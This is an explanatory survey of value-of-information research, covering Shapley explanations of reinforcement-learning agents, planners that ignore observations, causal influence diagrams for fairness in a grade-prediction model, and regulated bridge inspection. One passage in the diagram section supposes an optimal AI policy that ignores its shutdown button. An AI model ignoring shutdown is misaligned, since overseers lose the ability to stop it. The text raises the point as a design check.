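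Another rule keeps the visible features and fills in each hidden one with a value from a randomly chosen state. For agent A, this correctly gives the distance a share of zero. But it also requires knowing how the agent would respond to signs that never occur, such as a left arrow with "10 miles". Agent B has no defined response to that sign, because its two instructions conflict. A neural network would produce some action, but the sign would never have appeared in training, so the action need not be sensible.

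Beechey and colleagues prefer the first rule for this reason. They add that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so the zero for an unused feature would seldom apply. The first rule is reasonable for summarising how an agent behaves, but poor for a developer who suspects that a car is reading the wrong part of the sign, because the two parts always agree on the roads the car has driven.

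### Why a prediction is not a performance

Before SVERL, several researchers had applied Shapley values directly to an agent's value function, in work on traffic lights and power grids. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that this explains only the agent's estimate of its return in each state, not its performance.

Their simplest counterexample is a grid two squares wide. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, and the goals are two rows up. The agent loses a point for each move and gains 10 for reaching a goal. The best move is always north, so the value is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row.

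Someone who doesn't know where the agent is would predict a return of 8.5. If they learned that it is in the bottom row, they would lower the prediction to 8. Learning the column makes no difference, so the row's share of the change is −0.5. But the agent goes north whatever it sees and would earn 8 from the bottom row even if it saw nothing, so the row's contribution to its performance is zero.

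The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays optimally against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is zero for every position. The prediction is the same whichever squares are visible, so every square's share is zero. But in one position the opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent will lose unless it blocks. The outcome shares are correctly largest for those two squares, because an agent that couldn't see them might play elsewhere.

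Both cases go wrong because the value function is based on the agent seeing everything when it acts. Hiding a feature from the function changes the estimate but not the agent's behaviour.

The 2025 paper keeps predictions as a target of their own. In the road-sign example, an observer who sees nothing predicts 8.5. Either part of the sign lowers this to 8 at the first junction and raises it to 9 at the second:

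| | Whole sign | Arrow only | Distance only | Nothing | Arrow's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return, first junction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Predicted return, second junction | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The negative shares at the first junction mean that the sign is bad news about how far the car has to go, not that it harms the car.

Prediction shares can still be useful. In a dice game that Beechey and colleagues analyse, an agent can re-roll either or both of two dice and wins if they total at least 10 when the game ends. If the dice show 3 and 6, the 3 has a share of −0.22 and the 6 has a share of 0.23. In every state of the game, a die has a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. The shares work as advice here because changing a die changes the agent's chance of winning. By contrast, repainting a "10 miles"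 sign as "2 miles" would raise the predicted return without bringing the car any closer.

A feature's prediction shares always average to zero over all the states the agent visits, because the positive and negative shares cancel, as they do at the two junctions. The average therefore cannot summarise how important the feature is to predictions. Beechey and colleagues prove that the same is true for behaviour. Outcome shares do not have to cancel, and Agent A's arrow averages 2.5 points over the two junctions, but the researchers consider it unclear how to interpret such averages.

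### Games with more features

In a small version of Mastermind, the agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It loses a point for each wrong guess. After each guess, the agent learns how many letters are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. Beechey and colleagues follow one game in which the code is AB.

The agent first guesses AA. The empty board has a large positive share in this choice because it prompts an opening guess. It has a negative share in the predicted return because an empty board means the agent has no information yet. Its share in the outcome is zero because every opening guess is equally good.

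The agent then learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. It guesses BA. The clue has a large positive share in both the guess and the outcome, but a large negative share in the prediction. With two codes left, the agent can expect to lose another half point, whereas a clue of zero would have left only BB. The clue is therefore both useful and disappointing, which a single importance score could not show.

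On the third guess, the agent knows that the code is AB. The second guess and its clues now have high shares in all three.

The largest example is Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid with two mines, which has about 175,000 states. Each state has 16 squares and therefore 65,536 possible sets of visible features, which is close to the limit for exact calculation. In both positions that the researchers examine, the same square stands out in the behaviour and outcome shares. Several squares help to show where the first mine is, but only the number under this one shows where the second is. In the first position, this square is still unopened, and the agent opens it next.

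Two unopened squares with mines under them have negative outcome shares in the second position. Beechey and colleagues guessed that this is because the agent can open only unopened squares, so seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which here would end the game. They tested this guess, which the outcome shares alone could not confirm, by calculating each square's share in the probability of opening that same square. These shares were positive.

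Their third game shows why such checks are useful. In Taxi, a cab on a grid has to collect a passenger and take them to a destination, with a penalty for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. The 2023 paper reported that the cab's y coordinate contributed much more to its return than its x coordinate, because a cab that knew only x might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong square. The 2025 paper reports that the two coordinates had been swapped by accident. The explanation had sounded convincing because it described one real comparison, with x visible and y hidden, and ignored the others in the average.

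Calculating the shares exactly is infeasible for most real agents. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes FastSVERL, which trains a model to estimate the shares in a single step. The paper leaves open how to estimate state frequencies when states vary continuously, and whether the explanations help people. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* that SVERL does not show why an agent preferred one action to another.

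### Old habits or a fresh choice

SVERL can give a feature a negative outcome share even when the agent's policy is optimal. In another small grid, an agent starts in one of two bottom squares. From the left one it must go east, and from every other square it should go north. If it makes a wrong move, it loses a point and stays where it is.

The agent makes one seventh of its moves from the bottom-left square and two sevenths from each of the three squares on the right. If it sees nothing, it goes north with probability 6/7, whatever square it is in. If it sees that it is in the bottom row, this falls to 2/3, because a larger fraction of its moves from that row are east. For an agent in the bottom-right square, seeing the row lowers the expected return from 6.83 to 6.5, while seeing the column would raise it to 7, the maximum. The row's share is −0.17 and the column's is 0.33.

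The row does harm because the agent imitates its past behaviour instead of choosing the best move given what it can see. If it chose the best move and could see everything again afterwards, it would go north from the bottom-right square with or without the row, so the row would do no harm.

The difference is even clearer with the road signs. Suppose agent A can't see anything at its current junction but knows it is equally likely to be at either one. Turning left scores 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, averaging 8.5. Turning right scores 8 at the first and −1 at the second, averaging 3.5. A should therefore turn left, and it would average the same 8.5 if it could see the sign. The value of information about the sign is zero for a single decision.

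| At the second junction | Return with the sign | Return without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its old habits | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| The agent chooses again | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The 5 points measure how much agent A relies on the sign, while the zero shows that it doesn't need the sign, so neither figure can replace the other. An explanation of why this car turned left should mention the arrow, because the car was following it. An engineer deciding whether the car needs to read signs at these junctions should use the zero, provided the car could be given a better policy.

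Keeping the old policy fixed also helps people find faults. If a badly trained car turned off the map whenever it saw "2 miles", the distance would have a negative outcome share, which would point to the problem. If the car instead made a fresh optimal choice, it would ignore the distance, and the explanation would not show the fault.

### Masking a memory

Strauss and colleagues, whose method for crediting a robot's earlier observations appeared with the self-driving car, let the agent choose again. They hide parts of its recorded history instead of features of the present state. Their basic quantity is

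U_t(A | B) is the expected return from step t onwards, given history B, if the agent chooses its action at step t using only history A.

After step t, the agent gets its full history back and acts optimally. The value of some further observations T is

Λ_t(T; A | B) = U_t(A and T | B) − U_t(A | B).

In the three-decision tiger problem, suppose the agent has listened twice and has one decision left. The expected value of that decision, averaged over what the agent might have heard, is 0.745 × 6.678 + 0.255 × (−1) = 4.72. If we mask the first growl, the agent has only one clue, is too unsure to open a door, and scores −1. The first growl is therefore worth 5.72 at this decision. The same calculation gives 5.72 for the second growl and for the two together.

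One decision earlier, the first growl has no value, because the agent would listen a second time with or without it and would remember both growls by the last decision. Someone explaining the agent's decisions can therefore use the method to find which one an observation affects. However, the method hides the observation for only one decision, so it cannot show how the agent would have planned if it had expected to go without the observation for longer. The one-step reveal had a similar limit at the small crossroads, where it missed the benefit of seeing the lane twice.

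Strauss and colleagues prove that extra observations never have negative value as long as the evaluation uses no information beyond what the agent already had. They also use Λ to decide which memories a robot should retrieve, but that evaluation uses the whole history, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a tiger agent has been made to listen six times and has heard four growls from the left and two from the right. Given all six growls, the tiger is 97% likely to be on the left. If the agent recalls nothing, it listens again, for a reward of −1. If it recalls only the two growls from the right, it opens the left-hand door, for an expected reward of −96.7, so those two accurate memories have a value of about −96.

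The proposed estimator has two stages. The first learns the value of each action from complete recorded histories. The second learns to predict those values from the same histories with random parts masked. The robot therefore doesn't need separate runs in which it never made the observation.

When several observations contain the same information, the earliest gets the credit, but when two are useful only together, each gets full credit. In the tiger example, each growl would get 5.72, whereas the Shapley value would give each 2.86. The credit sets a minimum for the estimated value of the action that produced the observation. It isn't an extra reward, so the benefit isn't counted twice. Strauss and colleagues prove that this minimum is never too high when the values are exact, but it could be when they are estimated.

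They have not yet implemented the estimator. One foreseeable difficulty is that later actions may reveal a masked observation. If a robot always responds to a certain cue by turning right, masking the cue but leaving the turn in the record hides very little, and the estimator will give the cue too little credit.

### Planning as if future observations did not exist

The growls in the last example were already in the agent's memory. Laouar and colleagues apply the same kind of comparison to observations that have not happened yet. In their terms, a closed-loop planner will use each observation to choose its next action, and an open-loop planner commits to a sequence of actions in advance. At a belief b with d decisions left,

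VoI_d(b) = V_closed(b) − V_open(b).

In the tiger problem, this is the 5.72-point difference between the hearing agent (2.72) and the deaf one (−3).

This version compares using every future observation with using none. To find out where observations matter, Laouar and colleagues make the comparison afresh at every belief. V_open now means ignoring only the next observation, and V_closed means using it, with the same choice available again at the following step. The planner ignores the next observation if

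V_open(b) ≥ V_closed(b) − κ × |V_closed(b)|,

where κ is a small tolerance, such as 0.01 for 1%.

A planner that looks ahead d steps has to consider up to (actions × observations)^d histories, but only actions^d if it ignores what it might observe. For three steps of the tiger problem, this reduces the number from 216 to 27. The saving grows with the number of possible observations, which is about 1.5 million at each step in one of the test problems.

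Laouar and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in expected utility is at most

κ × R_max / (1 − γ) × (1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ),

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. This is a loose guarantee. With a tolerance of 1% and a discount factor of 0.95, it allows a loss of up to 20% of the most that any plan could earn.

Their planner, VOIMCP, gives the agent two versions of each action, one followed by the usual observation and one followed by a blank. The planner then simulates many random futures, as POMCP does, but lowers the score of each version with an observation by the fraction κ. The blanks exist only in these simulations. When the agent acts, it uses the real observation to update its belief before planning again.

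The researchers compared VOIMCP with three other planners on tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks with noisy sensors, and chasing an opponent in laser tag. Each planner ran 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision, and the results are averages over 1,000 trials. VOIMCP earned the highest average reward on all three problems. It also searched further ahead than the standard planner, PO-UCT, because it used fewer simulations on observations that made little difference.

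The open-loop planner, which ignored every future observation, did better than PO-UCT at collecting rocks. The observations may still have been useful, but PO-UCT had too few simulations, spread over too many possible observations, to make good use of any of them. A planner with a bonus for high-entropy observations did worse than the open-loop planner at both tracking and rock collecting. That fits the earlier concern about Pokharel's similar bonus, which worked in a maze with little irrelevant detail to investigate.

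VOIMCP beat the other planners with tolerances from 1% to 20%. Shrinking the tolerance as simulations accumulated improved its reward by at most 2.5% to 4.1%, depending on the problem. All three problems had large observation spaces, which favour a planner that can ignore observations. Laouar and colleagues acknowledge that VOIMCP could do badly where observations are very valuable but a short search doesn't reveal this, because the planner might keep choosing the blank versions.

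They prefer a percentage tolerance to a fixed number of points because it should not depend on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes nothing, but adding a constant does. Suppose the tiger agent also receives 1,000 points at the end of the game, whatever it does. Using the growls now raises its expected total from 997 to 1,002.72, a gain of less than 1%. With a tolerance of 1%, the planner would ignore every growl and give up the full 5.72 points. Like the electricity price at the power plant, the bonus doesn't affect which action is best, but here it changes whether the planner treats information as worth using.

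## A grade-prediction system: finding valuable information from a causal diagram

All the methods so far need numbers, such as rewards, probabilities or a trained policy. Early in a project, designers often know only which variables affect which others, but that can be enough to show that a fact has no value to an agent, whatever the numbers turn out to be.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find which information is valuable to an agent. Such a diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Some nodes stand for decisions and others for utility, which the agent tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision is called an information link and means the agent sees that variable before it decides.

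In their main example, a university uses a model to predict the grades of applicants. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and the university wants accurate predictions that don't treat applicants differently by gender or race. The diagram has these arrows:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

high school → predicted grade → accuracy

gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. In this hypothetical population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and gender has no effect on grades.

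An observation is material if the agent's best expected utility would fall without it. To test whether an unobserved variable has value of information, we add an arrow from it to the decision and check whether the new observation is material.

### Following the paths

The test uses d-separation, a way of reading from a diagram whether one variable can carry information about another. We list every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check each path against what is already known. Two rules decide whether a path is open:

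- If the arrows run through a middle variable (A → B → C) or out of it (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path. Once we know a student's school, for example, their race tells us nothing more about their education.
- If both arrows point into the middle variable (A → B ← C), the path is blocked until we know B or something that B affects.

The second rule is less intuitive. The two traffic signals that were useful only together are an example of it, if the first signal and the state of the road together determine the second signal's colour.

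To test whether an observation can be valuable, we treat the decision and the agent's other observations as known. If every path from the observation to any utility the decision can affect is then blocked, the agent can ignore the observation without loss.

When we test the high school, the known variables are gender and the predicted grade. Neither lies on the path from high school through education and grade to accuracy, so the path is open and the school may be worth knowing.

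For gender, the known variables are the high school and the predicted grade. The predicted grade blocks the path gender → predicted grade → accuracy. A longer path runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to the high school, and through education to accuracy. The predicted grade doesn't block this path, because both arrows point into it and its value is known, but the high school does, so gender has no value.

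Race is unobserved, so we first add an arrow from race to the predicted grade. The path from race to accuracy through education is blocked at the high school, and every other path is blocked there or at the predicted grade, so race has no value to a model that already observes the school. Education and the grade itself pass the test because each has an open path to accuracy. The test doesn't apply to accuracy, since the model can't observe the result of a prediction before making it.

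### Worth knowing and affecting the decision

The model's predictions can depend on an applicant's race even if observing race would not make them more accurate. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the decision. To find one in the diagram, we delete the information links that failed the previous test and check whether a path along the arrows still leads from the variable to the decision. The link from gender disappears, but the path race → high school → predicted grade remains.

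A response incentive, like Elizalde's rule for the power plant, concerns a change in the world. But it depends on whether the decision changes, while the rule's first stage depends on how good the situation is.

For example, suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools, North and South. North takes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and South takes the rest. At university, 80% of North's students get high grades, compared with 20% of South's. The model earns 1 point for each correct prediction of "high" or "low".

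The best model predicts "high" for North and "low" for South and is right 80% of the time. Without the school it would be right only half the time, so the value of information about the school is 0.3 points. Race adds nothing when the model already has the school as an input. But if a student from the first group had belonged to the second, they might well have gone to South, and the prediction would have been "low". The model predicts high grades for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, although the true figures are 68% and 32%. An audit that measured only the value of information about race would miss this dependence on race, which makes the gap between the groups look larger than it is.

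Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the high school from the model's inputs, which removes the response incentive on race. In the numerical example, this would also cut accuracy from 80% to 50%. Race would then be valuable information, because adding it as an input could raise accuracy to 68%.

| Variable | Value possible | Response incentive possible | Value possible, school hidden | Response incentive possible, school hidden |
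|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Because race has value of information in the redesigned system, the response incentive could return. If the university later gave the model applicants' home addresses, and race affected where people live, an optimal model could use the address to infer race, and race to infer the school. Everitt and colleagues recommend checking the value of information because a model can gain access to a sensitive attribute through correlations that nobody anticipated.

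They use an earlier definition of counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's race or gender been different. They prove that every optimal policy violates this condition exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. The university's model observes gender, so it could also be unfair by gender, but this would not make its predictions more accurate. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so a badly trained model might still be unfair in this way.

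People disagree about whether it is unfair for race to influence a prediction through a school or an address. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) discusses a model that predicts car accidents from marital status and home address. Race affects the address, and the address affects how many accidents get recorded. Some would consider it reasonable to use the address. The paper suggests combining the two tests, so that a system has an incentive to be unfair only if a sensitive attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. This rule seems too lenient, because it would clear both the university's original system, where race has no value of information, and the redesigned one, where race has no response incentive.

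Designers may also want a response incentive. For example, an AI system should respond to its shutdown button, but if the button has no response incentive in the diagram, some optimal policy ignores it.

### What "complete" means

Everitt and colleagues prove that their test for the value of information is complete for diagrams with one decision. A variable that fails the test has zero value for every set of numbers that fits the diagram. Any variable that passes has positive value for at least one such set, so no other test could rule out more variables from the diagram alone.

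A variable can pass and still have no value in a given system. Suppose 60% of South's students get high grades instead of 20%. The diagram stays the same and the school still carries information about the grade, but the best prediction is now "high" for both schools, so knowing the school has no value.

This is also why completeness was hard to prove. An open path shows that an observation can carry information about the utility, but that information might never improve a decision. Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this gap in a 1999 proof attempt. Everitt and colleagues close it by constructing, for any diagram with an open path, a decision problem in which the observation improves the decision. In the simplest case, the observation is a coin toss and the agent earns 1 point for matching it. The agent scores 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so the observation is worth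 0.5. If two arrows on the path point into the same variable, that variable shows whether two coins match, as the second traffic signal did. The agent then needs both observations to work out the hidden coin.

The test's results are reliable only if the diagram is correct. The diagram's strongest assumptions are its missing arrows, such as the absence of any route from gender to grades, and someone has to know that these assumptions are correct. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the test can't compare the strength of two incentives and that diagrams are awkward to use when causal relationships change over time.

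More recent work asks how large the value could be when the rewards are unknown. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, start from a tree of possible events and choices, which also specifies the situations the agent can't tell apart. They define the value of information as a ratio:

largest possible value of (expected utility with the information / expected utility without it),

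where the rewards can be any numbers that are not negative. A buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one, for instance, can at most double their expected utility by having it inspected. The buyer wants to accept a good car and decline a bad one, and no single choice does both.

Berker and colleagues prove that, for an agent that forgets nothing, the largest gain from perfect information is always a whole number. That number is the size of the largest group of outcomes in which a fully informed plan could reach every outcome but an uninformed plan could reach only one. For the university's model, which has two possible predictions, the largest gain is 2.

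This limit holds even if the model's inputs include the school. Adding the grade would raise its accuracy only from 80% to 100%, a ratio of 1.25. But suppose the university gave 4 points for each correct prediction that went against the school's usual result and 1 point for each other correct prediction. Without the grade, the model's expected score would be 0.8 points whichever prediction it made. With the grade, it would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 points, twice as high.

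The limit can fail if negative rewards are allowed. In the tiger problem with three decisions left, the limit is also 2, but knowing the tiger's location raises the agent's expected reward from 2.72 to 10, a ratio of 3.7. If we add 102 points to every outcome so that none is negative, the ratio falls to 1.07, although the information still raises the expected reward by 7.28 points. A ratio can therefore mislead when the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary.

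### Several decisions

The one-decision test doesn't cover most POMDPs, in which the agent acts repeatedly and one decision can affect what it sees at the next one. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the test to many such problems. If an agent remembers an observation at a later decision, their diagrams include an arrow from the observation to that decision too.

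A diagram is soluble if we can order the decisions so that the best rule for each doesn't depend on the rules used for earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past observations and actions always has a soluble diagram, so the complete test applies to a POMDP agent with full memory. It also applies to one that acts on an exact belief instead of the full history.

The extended test removes any information link that fails the one-decision test, then checks the remaining links again, because removing one link can block a path that another needed to pass. The order of removal doesn't affect the result. An observation can have value for a particular decision exactly when its link to that decision remains at the end.

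In the tiger problem, the tiger's location affects both the growls and the rewards, so an open path runs from the first growl, through the tiger's location, to the reward for the second decision. The link from the growl to that decision therefore stays in the diagram, although the growl has zero value for that decision under the standard rewards. If the agent lost only 10 points for opening the tiger's door, instead of 100, it would do best to open a door after one growl. Opening a door would be worth 7 points at the second decision, compared with 6 for listening again, and hearing the first growl before that decision would be worth 1 point.

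Adding a link in this test corresponds to a guaranteed reveal, not an unanticipated one, since the agent can revise its whole plan.

The test is complete for observations but not for remembering past decisions. Suppose an agent chooses a place to leave a key and later chooses where to look for it. The link from the first choice to the second passes the test, but the agent can plan always to use the same place, so it doesn't need to remember the first choice.

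Van Merwijk and colleagues also use the test to confirm that a robot uncertain about its user's goals can benefit from observing the user's instructions. They added the test to pycid, an open-source Python library for influence diagrams.

### When the agent forgets

Agents with limited memory often have insoluble diagrams. For example, suppose a tiger agent knows which decision it is at but remembers only the latest growl. It has listened twice, and the second growl came from the right. If its rule was always to listen twice, the probability that the tiger is on the right is 0.85. If its rule was instead to listen again only after a first growl from the left, and otherwise to open a door, then the first growl must have come from the left, and the probability is 0.5. The agent can't choose its last action well without knowing which rule it followed earlier. Many trained agents with a small,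 fixed memory have this problem, but forgetting things that no longer matter does not make a diagram insoluble.

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a simple example in which remembering a past decision has value. An agent sees a coin toss and makes a first decision. By its second decision, it has forgotten the coin and can see only its first decision. It earns 1 point if the second decision matches the coin. Its best plan is to record the result in its first decision and then copy that decision, which always earns the point. If it couldn't see its first decision, it would average 0.5 points, so remembering that decision is worth 0.5 points. The agents in Strauss and colleagues' pilot experiment used their actions in much the same way when they turned right and back to remind themselves of a cue.

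Carey and colleagues prove that any observation or remembered decision can have value if three conditions hold throughout the diagram. First, every decision must be able to affect the outcome. Second, everything the agent sees must have an open path to the outcome, given what else it sees and does at that decision. Third, the rule used at each decision could still carry information about the outcome even if we knew all the other decisions and observations.

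For some diagrams that fail the third condition, an earlier test by Lee and Bareinboim can show that an observation has no value. For the diagrams that neither result covers, nobody has proved whether an observation can have value.

To prove that an observation can have value, researchers have to construct a problem in which the agent does worse without it. This is difficult when the agent is forgetful, because it can pass information to itself by unexpected routes. Suppose the problem hides a bit from the agent at its last decision. At an earlier decision, the agent can pass on a random bit, and at the next, it can pass on the same bit, flipped if the hidden bit is 1. If the agent sees both at its last decision, it can compare them and recover the hidden bit. Carey and colleagues found ways to prevent this in some diagrams but not in general, and they left a complete test as an open problem.

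Berker and colleagues have since made progress on how much forgetting can matter by comparing an agent that forgets with the same agent given back its memory of what it saw and did. They again allow any rewards that are not negative. The largest possible ratio no longer has to be a whole number (it is 2.5 in one of their examples), and it is harder to calculate. For perfect information with full memory, finding the best fully informed plan can be very slow, but checking how large a gain a proposed plan allows is quick. For restored memory, even that check can be very slow.

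Their results require that the agent can tell apart any two decisions it faces in the same run. The tiger agent that remembers only the last growl it heard meets this requirement, because it knows which decision it is at. It would not if it also lost count of how many times it had listened.

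## Inspecting structures under regulation: when information lowers expected utility

A free observation cannot lower an optimal agent's expected utility, because the agent can ignore it. But the law may not let a bridge's owner ignore an inspection. Safety regulations can require an owner to repair or close a structure once its estimated risk of failure is too high, even if the owner would prefer to do neither. An inspection can push the estimate over that limit, so having one may lower the owner's expected utility.

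*Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (2021) studies maintenance under epistemic constraints, which are rules that depend on what the agent believes about the asset, not on the asset's actual condition. These rules can cause information avoidance, where information has negative value and the agent would refuse it even if it were free. They can also cause information overvaluation, where information is worth more to the agent than it would be without the rule, and even nearly irrelevant information can be worth a lot.

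### A compulsory repair

Suppose that part of a bridge is damaged with probability 5%, and that a damaged part will fail unless the owner repairs it. Failure costs the owner 100. Repair costs 20 and always works. The law requires repair when the probability of damage is above 10%.

A sensor always raises an alarm if the part is damaged, but it also raises one for about 30% of intact parts. An alarm occurs one time in three and raises the probability that the part is damaged to 15%. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 0.

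An owner who is free to choose will repair only above 20%, where the expected cost of failure exceeds the cost of repair. The sensor never raises the probability that far, so this owner never repairs, expects to lose 5 with or without the sensor, and gains nothing from it. Under the rule, the owner has to repair after every alarm and expects to lose 20 / 3 = 6.67. The value of the information is

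5 − 6.67 = −1.67.

The owner should turn down the sensor, and would even pay up to 1.67 to keep it off the bridge.

Changing the starting probability or the sensor gives very different results:

| Probability of damage | Sensor | Value if free to choose | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Alarm (15%) or silence (0%) | 0 | −1.67 |
| 9.5% | Moves the probability up or down by 1 point | 0 | −4.75 |
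| 10.5% | Moves the probability up or down by 1 point | 0 | 5.25 |
| 5% | Perfect | 4 | 4 |
| 10.5% | Perfect | 8.4 | 17.9 |

The sensor in the second and third rows reveals almost nothing, yet at a belief of 9.5% it has an even chance of forcing the owner to repair, and at 10.5% it has an even chance of lifting a repair requirement already in force. The owner's expected cost jumps from 10 to 20 at the limit, so a sensor that barely moves the belief can be worth almost anything between −10 and 10. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, prove this for a jump of any size. In their repair example, an owner below the limit would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid a reading, and up to 35% to avoid a nearly irrelevant one.

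Owners don't avoid a perfect sensor here, because if they know that the part is damaged, they want to repair it anyway. Improving a sensor can therefore change its value from negative to positive.

### Why the owner can't just ignore the alarm

Many rules leave the theorem intact. If the law forbids an action in a certain state, we can give that action an infinite cost in that state and solve the problem as usual. This works for a duty to repair every damaged bridge, but not for a duty to repair every bridge that is probably damaged, because what the owner may do then depends on the reading. The second rule applies even if the owner ignores the reading. Pozzi and colleagues compare it to a team of policemen who close the bridge when the estimated risk is too high.

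Plotting expected cost against the probability of damage shows the same result. For a free owner, the cost rises steadily to 20 at a probability of 20% and then stays level. This curve is concave, the mirror image of the convex value functions in the tiger problem. Under the rule, the cost rises to 10, jumps to 20 at the limit and then stays level. The sensor's two outcomes are a cost of 0 at 0% and a cost of 20 at 15%. A straight line between them has a height of 6.67 at 5%, where the curve is at 5, so the sensor raises the expected cost by 1.67.

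The 2021 paper shows that any cost curve that isn't concave allows information to have negative value for some belief and some sensor. We only need two beliefs whose connecting line passes above the curve, and a sensor that leads to exactly those two. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) proves the converse, that a single observation never has negative value under a policy whose value function is convex, even if the policy isn't optimal.

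### Readings over several years

Maintaining a real structure requires repeated decisions, so the 2021 paper models maintenance as a POMDP. The state is the hidden condition of the asset, the actions include repairing it and leaving it alone, and the observations come from sensors or inspectors. In the paper's numerical examples, a damaged part has a 12% chance of failing in the next period, so a limit of one third on the probability of damage corresponds to a 4% limit on the chance of failure.

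The usual POMDP algorithms are no help in evaluating the owner's policy, because they search for the best policy and the regulation forbids it. The paper uses finite-state controllers instead. A controller is a small set of nodes. Each node gives an action, and each possible observation leads to another node. "Repair after an alarm, otherwise wait" needs only two nodes, for example. The expected cost of starting at node n in state s is

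C(n, s) = cost of action a in state s + γ × sum over s′ and o of P(s′|s, a) × P(o|s′, a) × C(n′, s′),

where a is the node's action and n′ is the node that observation o leads to. There is one such equation for each pair of node and state, and solving them together gives the cost of the policy, however bad it is. For a fixed starting node, the cost is a straight line when we plot it against the belief. An unconstrained owner would always start at the node with the lowest line. A regulated owner must sometimes start at a higher one, which produces the jumps.

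The paper distinguishes the value of one observation now from the value of a flow of observations over time. A two-year version of the bridge example, again with invented numbers, shows how much the two can differ. The part starts with the same 5% probability of damage, and an intact part has a 5.5% chance of becoming damaged between the first year and the second, whether or not it has been repaired. Damage causes failure only at the end of the second year. The 10% limit applies in both years, and the sensor's errors are independent from one year to the next.

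| Readings | Expected cost, free | Value, free | Expected cost, under the rule | Value, under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.23 | – | 20 | – |
| First year only | 10.23 | 0 | 12.17 | 7.83 |
| Second year only | 7.40 | 2.82 | 7.40 | 12.60 |
| Both years | 6.58 | 3.65 | 13.40 | 6.60 |

The first-year reading was worth −1.67 when there was only one year, but now it is worth 7.83. Without any readings, the probability of damage grows to 10.2% by the second year, so the owner has to repair anyway. If the sensor raises no alarm in the first year, the probability stays below the limit.

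A free owner never does worse with more readings. The regulated owner does best with a reading in the second year alone and loses 6 by adding one in the first, because each year's sensor can trigger its own compulsory repair. An owner can therefore want a reading by itself but not as part of a monitoring programme, so a developer or regulator who knows only the value of a single observation can't predict whether the owner will want a permanent sensor.

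### What the regulator loses

A regulator may have good reasons for the 10% limit. Suppose that a failure costs society 200 in total, including the owner's 100. Repair is worthwhile for society when the probability of damage exceeds 20 / 200 = 10%. At a 5% probability of damage, the sensor reduces society's expected cost by 3.33, from 10 to 6.67, even though the owner would pay to avoid having it.

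The law can make this worse if it punishes owners for knowing about a risk. Pozzi and colleagues point out that courts usually treat recklessness, which means knowingly exposing others to a risk, more severely than negligence. An owner who expects bad news may therefore prefer not to inspect, and to be negligent rather than reckless. They also cite an environmental clean-up project that limited its field sampling to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that showed the project was on course.

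Pozzi and colleagues' main remedy is to change the owner's costs until the rule is unnecessary. In the bridge example, a fine of 100 for each failure would give the owner the same costs as society. The owner would then repair above a 10% chance of failure and value the sensor at 3.33. A subsidy of 10 for each repair would also move the owner's threshold to 10%, but the sensor would be worth only 1.67 to the owner. The owner would therefore refuse to pay 2 or 3 for it, although society would benefit. Pozzi and colleagues suggest also subsidising information in such cases. A fine avoids this problem but works only if the owner can pay it after a collapse.

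They also work out how to combine fines and subsidies so that the payments balance. This requires the regulator to estimate how the probability of failure varies across the structures it oversees. A simpler option is to require inspections by law, as some codes already do.

### Other ways for information to hurt

Information can also lower expected utility without regulation if the owner voluntarily follows a poor policy. The 2019 paper simulates a system of three deteriorating parts, each in good, worn or bad condition. The owner repairs a part only when an observation shows it to be bad. The lifetime cost is 665.09 with observations that are 96% accurate and 665.94 with perfect observations. The increase of 0.85 is only about 0.1%, but it is larger than the simulation's margin of error of about 0.22. A likely reason is that the less accurate observations sometimes led the owner to repair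 a worn part by mistake, and some of those early repairs were worthwhile. For an owner who plans optimally, perfect observations save about 25% of the cost of having no observations.

A wrong model of the world can also make information lower expected utility. Suppose no rule applies to the bridge, but the owner thinks the sensor never gives false alarms. The owner repairs after every alarm, which happens one time in three, and the expected loss is 6.67 instead of 5. Pozzi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, since an agent that doubts its model should expand it to include the doubt. However, an agent with a wrong model doesn't always know to doubt it.

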